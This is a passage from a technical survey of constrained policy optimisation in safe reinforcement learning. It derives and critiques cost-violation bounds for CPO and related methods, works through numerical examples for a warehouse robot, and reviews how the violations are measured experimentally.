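Estimating a new policy's cost from the old policy's states leaves an error, which Achiam and colleagues bound. For any two policies,

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\;a\sim\pi'}\Big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)+\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\pi',\pi)[s]\Big].$$

Here $\varepsilon=\max_s\big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)]\big|$ is the largest absolute change in expected cost, from any state, when the new policy $\pi'$ chooses one action and the old policy $\pi$ chooses the rest.

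The proof starts from the exact cost difference, which averages the same advantages over the new policy's states. Switching to the old policy's states changes that average by at most $\varepsilon$ times the summed absolute difference between the two state distributions. This sum is twice the TV distance between the state distributions, and that TV distance is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average TV distance between the policies' action distributions.

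For the robot that lingers half the time, $\varepsilon$ is 0.36 and the inequality bounds the cost return by 3.6. The basic TV bound gives 4.5, and the true value is 1.41. The new bound is tighter because it uses the robot's actual advantages instead of the worst case.

A cautious learner could convert the TV distance to KL and require that the whole bound not exceed the limit. If the costs are exact and the starting policy is within the limit, every later policy will be too. If the robot starts from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and changes only how often it takes the shortcut, this rule lets it raise that probability from 10% to 12.7% in one update. Achiam and colleagues expected such steps to be too small in practice when $\gamma$ is close to 1. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers still generally leave the bound's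 constants out of training because large constants put too much weight on the constraint.

CPO drops the correction and limits the KL divergence instead:

$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;&\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\;a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\ \text{subject to}\;\;&J_C(\pi_k)+\sum_{s}\frac{d^{\pi_k}(s)}{1-\gamma}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\le d,\\ &\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.\end{aligned}$$

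The first line maximises the estimated gain in reward, where $A^{\pi_k}$ is the reward advantage. The second keeps the estimated cost within the limit. The third defines the trust region, the set of policies within an average KL divergence of $\delta$ from the current one, with the average taken over the current policy's states. Any solution satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

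The proof starts from the second line. The new policy satisfies it, so the terms in the error bound other than the TV term sum to at most $d$. Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities bound the average TV distance by $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, and $2\sqrt{\delta/2}=\sqrt{2\delta}$.

With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the added term is about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a cost return above 100, so the bound is vacuous once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma=0.995$ in their experiments, which raises the term to about $5{,}600\,\varepsilon$. Because $\varepsilon$ is a maximum over all states, including those the current policy never visits, data from that policy cannot establish its value.

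The whole-trajectory argument that improved the basic bound also works here. It bounds the TV distance between the two state distributions by $\sqrt{\gamma\delta/(2(1-\gamma))}$, which reduces the added term to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\gamma\delta}\;\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}},$$

or about $141\,\varepsilon$ for the same settings. This requires the trust region to use the divergence of the old policy from the new one, which is the opposite of CPO's direction.

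The bound is more informative for the robot, whose horizon is short. Suppose the robot starts from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a trust region of 0.02 nats, and again changes only the shortcut probability. The estimated cost reaches the limit of 1.3 when this probability is 14.9%. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.044, so the theorem guarantees a cost return of at most 2.1, while the true cost return is 1.28. The estimate is slightly too high because a robot that enters the zone more often spends less time in the aisle, where it could take another shortcut. The estimate can also be too low, as it was for the robot that lingers.

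### Why the errors do not accumulate

With a fixed reference policy, $K$ updates that each move the learner by the same TV distance can take it $K$ times that distance from the reference, and the added term in the basic bound can grow by the same factor. CPO avoids this because it measures $J_C(\pi_k)$ again before every update and uses it in the constraint. If the current policy is 0.1 over the limit, the next policy's estimated cost has to be at least 0.1 lower. The next measurement therefore includes the error from the previous update, and the algorithm can correct for it.

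After its first update, the robot measures a cost return of 1.28. Its second update can raise the estimated cost by only 0.02, compared with the initial margin of 0.4. The bound after the second update is again 1.3 plus the term for a single update.

This reasoning assumes that each update has a solution. One exists when $\pi_k$ is within the limit, because $\pi_k$ itself satisfies both constraints. But the theorem allows $\pi_{k+1}$ to exceed the limit, and the trust region around such a policy may contain no policy with a low enough estimated cost. Achiam and colleagues attribute these cases to approximation errors, though they can also occur when every quantity is computed exactly.

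The algorithm then has to concentrate on reducing cost, and a weaker bound applies. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove for their extension of CPO that a step minimising the estimated mean cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The right-hand side starts from the current policy's cost instead of the limit, so the worst-case figures add up over several such steps in a row.

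The theorem also assumes exact values for the current cost return and the advantages. An estimate of the cost return that is 0.5 too low lets the next policy exceed the limit by another 0.5. Such errors are likely at the start of training. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) reports that its own safety guarantee fails during this period because the learned cost function is still wrong.

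The theorem also does not cover the learner's initial policy. A randomly initialised neural network may exceed the limit from its first episode. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) reports that the initial policies of CPO and other algorithms did not reliably meet the limit on a simulated swimming robot. Even if the learner starts from a known safe policy, its second policy may exceed the limit by the full added term. An engineer could lower the limit in advance by that amount, but with a term of $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$ this would often leave no feasible policy.

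### From the theorem to a working algorithm

Solving the update exactly is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters. CPO therefore replaces the estimated reward and cost with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. For a change $x$ in the parameters, the problem becomes

$$\max_x\;g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}x\le0,\qquad \tfrac12x^{\top}Hx\le\delta.$$

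The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the estimated reward and cost, $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit (negative if it is within it), and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters change. The smallest KL divergence that moves the estimated cost exactly to the limit is

$$\kappa=\frac{c^2}{2\,b^{\top}H^{-1}b}.$$

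If the current policy is within the limit and $\kappa>\delta$, no step in the trust region can reach the limit, so the cost constraint has no effect. When $\kappa\le\delta$, the cost limit passes through the trust region, and the algorithm has to trade reward against cost. With a single constraint, there is a formula for the best step. If the current policy is over the limit and $\kappa>\delta$, the problem has no solution.

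In that case CPO takes a recovery step that spends the whole trust region on reducing cost and ignores reward:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

After either kind of step, a line search shortens the proposed change until the estimated constraints hold on the recorded data. This corrects errors from the linear and quadratic approximations but not errors in the estimates themselves, because the search uses the same data and never runs the new policy.

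To leave room for these errors, Achiam and colleagues also constrain a deliberate overestimate of the cost, a method they call cost shaping. They train a second network to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and they add this probability to the true cost. Since the probability is never negative, a policy that keeps the shaped cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The shaped cost also rises before the agent reaches an unsafe state, so the algorithm gets an earlier signal to learn from.

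### The Circle and Gather experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of simulated task. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running quickly around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it picks up. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, which was used only in Circle. They averaged each result over training runs with different random seeds, five for the point mass and ten for the others.

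The main comparison was with a primal-dual method that used equivalent trust-region steps. That method adjusts its cost penalty gradually across updates, whereas CPO calculates the penalty from scratch each time.

CPO's average cost settled near the limit in all five combinations of agent and task, and almost exactly at the limit for the point mass. The primal-dual method usually finished within the limit but often overcorrected or undercorrected during training. When the ant learned to run in Circle, at about iteration 350, its cost spiked before the penalty could adjust. A very high starting penalty kept the point mass within the limit but could also reduce reward substantially.

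Fixed penalty weights were also hard to set. For the ant in the Circle task, a weight of 1 produced policies with very high costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn reward.

In four of the five combinations, the main results report the shaped cost that CPO constrained rather than the true cost. In a separate comparison on true cost, shaping almost eliminated CPO's remaining errors, and CPO came close to satisfying the constraint even without shaping. The experiments also collected 50,000 or 100,000 steps of experience before every update. A physical robot could rarely gather that much data between updates, so its cost estimates would be less accurate.

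Later tests of CPO were less favourable. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that it exceeded the limit on navigation tasks with obstacles. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) found that CPO violated the constraint in all four tasks used for comparison. Ray, Achiam and Amodei had already reported this problem in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* found clear violations on a simulated ant.

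These papers mostly attribute the failures to approximations in the practical algorithm. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that no theory describes the gap between CPO's exact update and its approximate one. The failures therefore do not contradict the theorem, which covers only the exact update.

### Starting an update from a policy over the limit

CPO's theorem gives no figure for an update that has no solution. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, fill this gap by splitting the update in two. The first step maximises reward within the trust region and ignores cost. The second moves to the closest policy whose estimated cost is within the limit, however far away that is. For a current policy within the limit, they prove the same bound as CPO. For one already over the limit, the bound becomes

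$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;d+\frac{\sqrt{2(\delta+\kappa)}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the KL divergence needed to return to the limit. It grows with the square of the violation. If returning takes 0.03 nats and $\delta$ is 0.01, the added term doubles from $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$ to $2{,}800\,\varepsilon$.

The sum $\delta+\kappa$ is valid in the quadratic approximation, where the move back to the limit and the remaining part of the reward step are at right angles, so their squared lengths add. KL divergences do not add up in general. As printed, the cost constraint in the second step omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ that CPO applies to the advantage, which the bound requires.

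Yang and colleagues tested the projection method on two of the tasks from the CPO paper and two traffic-control tasks. On average, it had more than 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) found no such reward advantage in a later comparison on eight tasks, and they describe the method as one of the more conservative algorithms.

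Trying to return to the limit in a single update can also be too aggressive. *CSPO* (2026) calculates the smallest update that would do so, but warns against aiming exactly for the limit when the gradient estimates are noisy. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) study tasks where the only acceptable cost is zero. They require each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, which leaves some freedom to improve reward, whereas CPO's recovery step leaves none.

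Even a simple recovery step matters in practice. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* reports that removing this step from its algorithm on a point-mass version of Circle increased reward but let the cost reach 15, far above the limit.

### Fitting the policy after the constraint

Liu and colleagues also split each update in two, but in the opposite order. For each recorded state, they first calculate a target distribution over actions that earns as much reward as possible while meeting the cost constraint and staying near the current policy. The target multiplies the current policy's action probabilities by

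$$\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_C(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

and rescales them to sum to 1. Here $Q_r$ and $Q_C$ are the Q-values for reward and cost, $\lambda$ sets the penalty on cost, and $\eta$ controls how far the target can move. A neural network then learns to imitate the target, within a trust region of size $\delta$.

The imitation step has no cost constraint of its own, so the bound has an extra term:

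$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;d+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In CPO, the constraint keeps the estimated cost within the limit, but the proof here can only assume that the estimate exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which adds an extra term to the bound. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, this term raises the total only from $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$ to $1{,}500\,\varepsilon$. At $\delta=10^{-6}$, CPO's term falls to $14\,\varepsilon$, but the total here is still $114\,\varepsilon$. The extra term vanishes only when $\varepsilon$ is zero, as it is when the two policies agree in every state. A small average KL divergence does not guarantee this, because the policies can still differ sharply in a rarely visited state.

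The method makes it easier to find a feasible target. Liu and colleagues recommend a smaller trust region for the imitation step than for the target, so if $\pi_k$ meets the limit but the imitation step produces a bad policy, $\pi_k$ is still close enough to serve as the next target.

The experiments covered five robot tasks with ten seeds each. The method reached the same reward as algorithms that learn only from fresh data, including CPO, while accumulating 100 to 1,000 times less cost. Much of this difference may come from reusing old data, which reduces the number of interactions the agent needs and therefore its chances to incur costs.

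### Limiting the probability of a high cost

The updates so far constrain only the expected cost. Tangri and Calliess instead require the cost of a single run to exceed the limit with probability at most $p$. Cantelli's inequality bounds this probability using only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a run's cost. The requirement holds if

$$d-\mu\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac1p-1}\;\sigma.$$

For $p=0.02$, the mean must be seven standard deviations below the limit. This is very conservative, but no weaker condition that uses only the mean and variance works for every distribution of costs.

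CPO's estimates work for costs that add up step by step, but the variance of a run's total cost is not a sum over steps. Tangri and Calliess therefore add the cost accumulated so far to the state, which lets them write the square of the total cost as such a sum. They can then bound the violation of the new condition after each update. Their bound contains the same factor $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ as CPO's, multiplied by terms that grow with $1/p$, so it becomes looser as the permitted probability $p$ falls. They state that their bound, like CPO's, omits any error from estimating costs and advantages.

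They compared their algorithm with CPO on three simulated tasks, using 30 seeds and $p=0.02$. For this comparison, CPO directly constrained the probability of exceeding the limit. The figures cover the second half of training.

| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Training runs that met the 2% requirement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a battery budget | Cantelli | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
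| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Point mass among hazards | Cantelli | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Icy lake grid | Cantelli | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

The new method was safer in every task and earned less reward. On the point-mass task, a competing method that constrains the average cost of the worst episodes met the requirement equally often and earned a reward of 6.4.

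The theorem explains little of this success. The experiments did not discount costs, and the bound becomes infinite as the cost discount factor approaches 1. In the first two tasks, every run also converged to policies that violated the Cantelli condition. Most of these policies still met the 2% requirement because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative.

One can constrain the long-run average cost per step instead of raising the discount factor towards 1. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a worst-case bound on how much a trust-region method modelled on CPO can violate such a constraint.

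### Trust regions that stay inside the limit

Milosevic and colleagues add to the KL divergence a term that becomes infinite as a policy's cost return approaches the limit, so any trust region of finite size contains only policies within the limit.

One version of the term uses a logarithm. Let $r$ be the new policy's safety margin divided by the current policy's. The added distance is a weight $\beta$ times

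$$\log r+\frac1r-1.$$

This is zero when the margin stays the same and about 0.31 when it halves. With $\beta=1$ and a trust region of 0.01, an update can use at most 13% of the remaining margin, even if the KL part is zero. The robot's first update could therefore raise its cost return from 0.9 to no more than about 0.95. Later updates could bring the cost closer to the limit but could not cross it.

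This guarantee applies only to the exact update, which requires knowing the new policy's cost return before running it. The practical algorithm, C-TRPO, replaces that cost return with the same first-order estimate as CPO, so its policies can leave the safe set. Milosevic and colleagues prove a worst-case bound like CPO's, with a smaller effective trust region because the barrier term uses up part of $\delta$. Their formula has one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because they measure cost per step. For total discounted cost, the factor is squared, as in CPO.

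A barrier can also go into the objective. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) maximises reward plus a small multiple of the logarithm of the safety margin. This discourages the learner from approaching the limit. Unlike a barrier in the distance, it also changes which policy is best, so the method converges to an approximately optimal policy.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight simulated tasks, using five seeds each. C-TRPO earned rewards close to those of the best algorithms and finished within the cost limit overall, whereas CPO finished above the limit. The amount by which C-TRPO exceeded the limit, summed over training, was also notably lower than for the other high-reward algorithms. Part of the improvement may come from a stricter recovery rule. After a violation, C-TRPO keeps reducing cost until it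 reaches 80% of the limit, which makes another immediate violation less likely. Tests that removed each component indicated that both the new distance and the recovery rule helped.

In most tasks, violations became less frequent during training. Milosevic and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's distance estimates improve over time, which would make the barrier least reliable for the earliest policies.

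## Why the assumptions are weakest early in learning

The cost bounds for a learned policy assume that the policy is close to a known one and that the cost estimates are accurate. Both assumptions are hardest to meet in the first updates, when the learner has little data and may be far from any safe policy.

### Assumed, encouraged and enforced closeness

Some theorems, such as the one by Koirala and colleagues, assume that the KL divergence is small but do not restrict the policies that the learner tries during training.

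Other methods encourage the policy to stay close to the reference by subtracting $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reward. The best policy under this objective scores at least as well as the reference, so its divergence is at most the estimated gain in reward divided by $\beta$. That gain depends on the task and the estimates. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the robot's reference policy lingers in the unsafe zone with probability 0.1. If the robot estimates that lingering earns 1 more than leaving, the optimal policy under the penalty lingers 23% of the time and its divergence from the reference is 0.07 nats. If the estimate is 5, perhaps because of an early error, the policy lingers 94% of the time and its divergence is 2.0 nats.

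An algorithm enforces closeness when it measures each proposed policy's divergence and rejects any that is too far away. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* describes such a check. After each update, the algorithm compares the average KL divergence from the old policy with a limit of 0.01 nats. If the divergence is too large, it shrinks the step and tries again, up to 20 times. If every attempt fails, it keeps the old policy.

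A check that only stops further training can leave the policy over the divergence limit. The training loops in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* and *CSPO* measure the divergence after each small step and stop once it exceeds the limit. As printed, both keep the step that crossed it. If the limit is 0.01 nats and one step raises the divergence from 0.009 to 0.013, the next policy to run has a divergence of 0.013.

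Only an enforced limit constrains the policy that actually runs, and even then only on average over a sample of the old policy's states.

### Where the learner starts

A learner usually starts with either a random policy or a copy of a safe policy. Suppose a state has ten actions. The reference policy chooses one action with probability 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the others. The optimal policy does the same, but with a different action at 0.99. The table gives the distance from each starting policy to the reference and optimal policies.

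| Starting policy | Compared with | KL of the start from the other policy | KL in the reverse direction | TV distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reference | 3.82 | 2.22 | 0.89 |
| Random | Optimal | 3.82 | 2.22 | 0.89 |
| Copy of reference | Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of reference | Optimal | 6.72 | 6.72 | 0.99 |

Pinsker's inequality bounds the random learner's TV distance from the reference policy by 1.38 or 1.05, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. TV distance can't exceed 1, so neither bound gives any information.

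The cost bound would be uninformative even if the TV distance were known exactly. If the distance is 0.89 in every state and $\gamma=0.9$, the basic TV bound allows an extra cost of 89 times $c_{\max}$, but no policy can have a cost return above 10 times $c_{\max}$. The bound is vacuous once the average TV distance reaches $1-\gamma$. A learner that copies the reference most of the time and otherwise acts at random would have to keep random choices below about 11% of decisions at $\gamma=0.9$, or 1.1% at $\gamma=0.99$, for the bound to be informative.

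Random actions do little harm in some tasks, but in the warehouse example they exceed the limit. A robot that chooses each action with probability one half spends half its time in the zone after the first step, so its cost return is 4.5, compared with a limit of 1.3.

A copy of the reference is safe, but in the table it is farther from $\pi^*$ than the random learner because it puts high probability on the wrong action. Neither starting policy is close enough to $\pi^*$ for the bounds that rely on that distance.

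A safe starting policy may also be little use for the task. One experiment in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and a fall counts as a failure. Every algorithm starts from a controller that keeps the robot standing still. The main reward is for walking quickly, so the robot has to leave the behaviour that kept it upright to earn it.

### Why early cost estimates tend to be too low

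Once the learner starts to change its policy, it has to predict the cost of policies it has not run. Most algorithms use a cost critic for this, a neural network trained to estimate the future cost of each state or action. An untrained critic's predictions are arbitrary, and a safe starting policy produces little data about dangerous actions. The robot's reference policy lingers in the zone on about one step in a hundred, so 100 steps of experience would contain about one example of lingering, the action that matters most for predicting cost.

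Errors in both directions are more of a problem because the algorithm uses the estimates to choose between policies. Suppose it considers ten updates, each with a true cost return of 1.4, above the robot's limit of 1.3. Each estimate is independently too high or too low by 0.2, with equal probability. The estimates are correct on average, but there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them is 1.2. An algorithm seeking reward within the limit will then choose an update that appears to satisfy the constraint but violates it. With enough data to reduce the errors to 0.05, it would reject all ten.

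Training the critic can add a further bias. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* points out that when an algorithm is over the limit and trying to reduce cost, it may update the critic using the lowest estimated cost among the next actions. The expected minimum of several noisy estimates is at most the true minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a}\big(Q_C(s,a)+\text{noise}_a\big)\big]\;\le\;\min_{a}Q_C(s,a).$$

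For example, if two actions both have a true cost of 1 and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the lower estimate averages 0.9. The critic uses this figure to calculate the costs of earlier states, so it underestimates those too. If the same error of 0.1 recurs in every state, the total underestimate grows to $0.1\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.9 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 9.9 at $\gamma=0.99$.

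Many constrained algorithms train a policy to prefer actions with low estimated cost rather than taking this minimum explicitly. This can have a similar effect. The formal argument for this case uses a result about overestimated rewards and assumes that the critic does not already overestimate cost on average. It explains how an underestimate persists through policy updates better than it explains how the underestimate arises.

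The same work supports this diagnosis with measurements from training CPO and PID Lagrangian, a primal-dual method that sets the cost penalty with a feedback controller. It compared each critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low across several simulated tasks. Choosing low estimates may not have caused the whole error, because a critic can also lag behind when a changing policy becomes more dangerous.

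### Raising the estimate near remembered danger

The proposed remedy is Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), which adds an artificial cost near states where the agent has recently incurred a real one. After each round of data collection, the algorithm stores these unsafe states in a memory. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and calculates

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi_0}{\ell_i^2+\xi_0}},\qquad \xi_0=0.001,$$

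where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$th stored state in a compressed representation. A stored state at distance 0 contributes 1 to the sum, while one at distance 0.1 contributes about 0.09. The warning is therefore strong only close to known danger. MICE normalises this intrinsic cost, multiplies it by a weight $\beta$ and adds it to the real cost when it trains the critic. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty above.)

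The weight rises when the critic underestimates cost and falls when it overestimates. The true cost is unavailable, so the algorithm uses the discounted cost of sampled runs, which is a noisy estimate when there are few runs. The weight also includes a factor of $\gamma^n$ after $n$ updates. At $\gamma=0.99$ this factor is below 0.01 after 500 updates, so the correction is concentrated early in training, when it is most needed. But the memory starts empty, so MICE cannot help the agent avoid the first unsafe state it meets. For applications such as driving, the paper suggests filling the memory from existing data.

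The theorem for MICE subtracts the intrinsic cost from CPO's bound:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;d-I+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $I$ is the expected discounted sum of $\beta c^I$, and the other symbols mean the same as for CPO. This is similar to lowering the cost limit by $I$, which depends on how often the policy visits states near the dangerous ones stored in memory.

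With the experimental settings of $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the last term is still about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.07, $I$ would have to reach 98 to bring the bound down to the limit. The convergence proof also requires the intrinsic cost to decay to zero, at which point the bound is the same as CPO's.

The bound has two further problems as a guarantee for early learning. The proof uses the exact cost advantages, so it leaves out the estimation error that MICE is meant to correct. It also defines $I$ over the states that the new policy visits, although the update constrains the intrinsic cost over the old policy's states. If the new policy goes near remembered unsafe states more often than the old policy does, the printed bound subtracts too much.

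The experiments are stronger evidence for the method than the theorem is. They cover four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits, all with a cost limit of 25. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In the navigation tasks, MICE reduced violations during training while earning similar or higher rewards than the alternatives. In the running tasks, *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* reports zero constraint violations throughout training, but this is based on curves of average cost, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit. The paper doesn't give total violations, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other work.

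Taking the higher of two separately learned cost estimates reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, and MICE's estimates were closer to the true costs. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 reduced reward, and a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than 3 did. Adding a larger constant to every estimate therefore does not reliably make the learner safer, which suggests that it matters where the extra cost applies.

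### A critic that overestimates on purpose

Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), an earlier method, deals with the same problem by training the critic to overestimate danger. Its only safety signal is whether the agent has failed, and a failure ends the episode. The undiscounted cost return of a policy is then its probability of failing in an episode, and the limit $\chi$ is the largest acceptable probability of failure.

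The critic's training objective raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data, so untried actions look more dangerous than familiar ones. Before the policy has changed, however, the recorded actions come from almost the same policy, so the two adjustments nearly cancel. The formula that sets their weight has the same problem, because it divides by a quantity that is zero when successive policies are identical.

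CSC also filters actions before running them. The theoretical version draws actions from the policy until it finds one whose estimated risk is at most

$$(1-\gamma)\big(\chi-\hat V_C\big),$$

where $\hat V_C$ is the average failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 3% and a previous failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. In the first round the algorithm sets $\hat V_C$ equal to $\chi$, so the threshold is exactly zero and an untrained critic may reject every action.

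The practical version considers up to 100 sampled actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that risk is above the threshold. While the critic is inaccurate, this can favour the actions whose risk the critic underestimates most. The filter also makes the policy that runs different from the one that passed the KL check. If only a tenth of the original policy's probability lies on actions that pass the filter, restricting the policy to those actions gives it a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the original.

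The theorem bounds the failure probability after each update. With probability at least $1-\omega$,

$$V_C^{\text{new}}\;\le\;\chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the previous policy's failure rate, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. The error $\zeta$ is large when there are few episodes. If a policy fails 3% of the time, its observed failure rate over 100 episodes has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

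The high-probability statement covers this sampling error but assumes that $\Delta$ is positive. Unlike the bound for MICE, it shows how much overestimation the learner would need. At $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the values used in the experiments, $\Delta$ must exceed $14\,\varepsilon$ to offset the last term. Since $\varepsilon$ is unknown before the update, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* uses its largest possible value of 2, which requires $\Delta$ to exceed 28. But the critic's estimates are probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so the overestimate of an advantage cannot exceed 2. The worst-case condition therefore cannot be met unless the KL limit is below about $5\times10^{-5}$ nats, roughly 200 times smaller than the one used.

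A second theorem bounds the total number of failures if $\chi$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ counts the updates. This schedule is most permissive at the start. Over 10,000 updates with one episode each, the first 1% of episodes account for about 9% of the total allowance.

The experiments used five simulated tasks: two in which a vehicle avoids traps, two in which a robot arm pushes a block, and the walking task. Each main comparison used four seeds and a failure limit of 3%. CSC's failure rates were up to 50% lower than those of earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better rewards. CPO's failure rate also fell to near zero eventually, but much later than CSC's.

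The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, each of up to 500 steps. Failures still occurred when the limit was zero, mainly because of early errors in the critic. Without earlier data to learn from, an agent that learns about danger only by failing cannot avoid some failures.

### Different verdicts on the same run

How serious these early violations appear depends on how researchers add them up. Suppose a learner runs ten policies with a cost limit of 25. In run A, their cost returns are 60, 45, 30, 20, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 and 20. In run B, every policy has a cost return of 26.

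| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final policy | 20, within the limit | 26, over the limit |
| Average cost | 25, exactly at the limit | 26, over the limit |
| Sum of positive violations | 60 | 10 |
| Largest violation | 35 | 1 |
| Policies over the limit | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Policies over the limit after the first 30% of training | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Run A has the lower final cost and average cost, although its total violation is six times as large. It is the better result if training takes place in a simulator and only the last policy will control a real robot. But if all ten policies control a real robot, the first one's cost is more than twice the limit.

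Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as meeting constraints during both training and deployment, but common measures often leave out the beginning of training. The main results in *CSPO* are costs averaged over the last 100 rounds of training, and its measure of how often a policy breaks the limit excludes the first 30% of training. Run A has no violations by the second measure.

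*CSPO* also measures "time to safety", the number of training rounds between the start of a violation and the return to the limit. Run A takes three rounds. CSPO averaged between 2.3 and 7.5 rounds on three simulated running robots, depending on the robot and on how sharply cost responded to changes in the policy. Time to safety does not reflect the size of the violation, so Run A would have the same value if its first policy had a cost return of 600 instead of 60.

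## Methods that keep the learner near a baseline policy

A trusted policy helps a learner most at the start of training, when the learner's own cost estimates are poor, but can hold the learner back later. Some algorithms therefore measure the learner's distance from a fixed baseline policy throughout training and vary how strongly that distance restricts the learner. Whether to loosen or tighten the restriction when costs rise depends on whether the baseline is safe.

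### A region that widens during training

Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, allow the baseline to break the cost limit. It might, for example, imitate a human driver who did not know about the limit. Their algorithm, SPACE (Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration), adds a second limit to the CMDP:

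$$J_D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_B)[s_t]\Big]\;\le\;h_D.$$

Here $\pi_B$ is the baseline and $h_D$ is the largest total divergence allowed. $J_D$ adds up the divergence along the learner's trajectories, so it equals the average KL divergence over the learner's states divided by $1-\gamma$. For the robot that lingers half the time, with the cautious policy as its baseline, the average is 0.072 nats and $J_D$ is 0.72.

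The whole-trajectory version of the basic bound takes a simple form in terms of $J_D$:

$$J_C(\pi)\;\le\;J_C(\pi_B)+\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{J_D(\pi)}{2}}.$$

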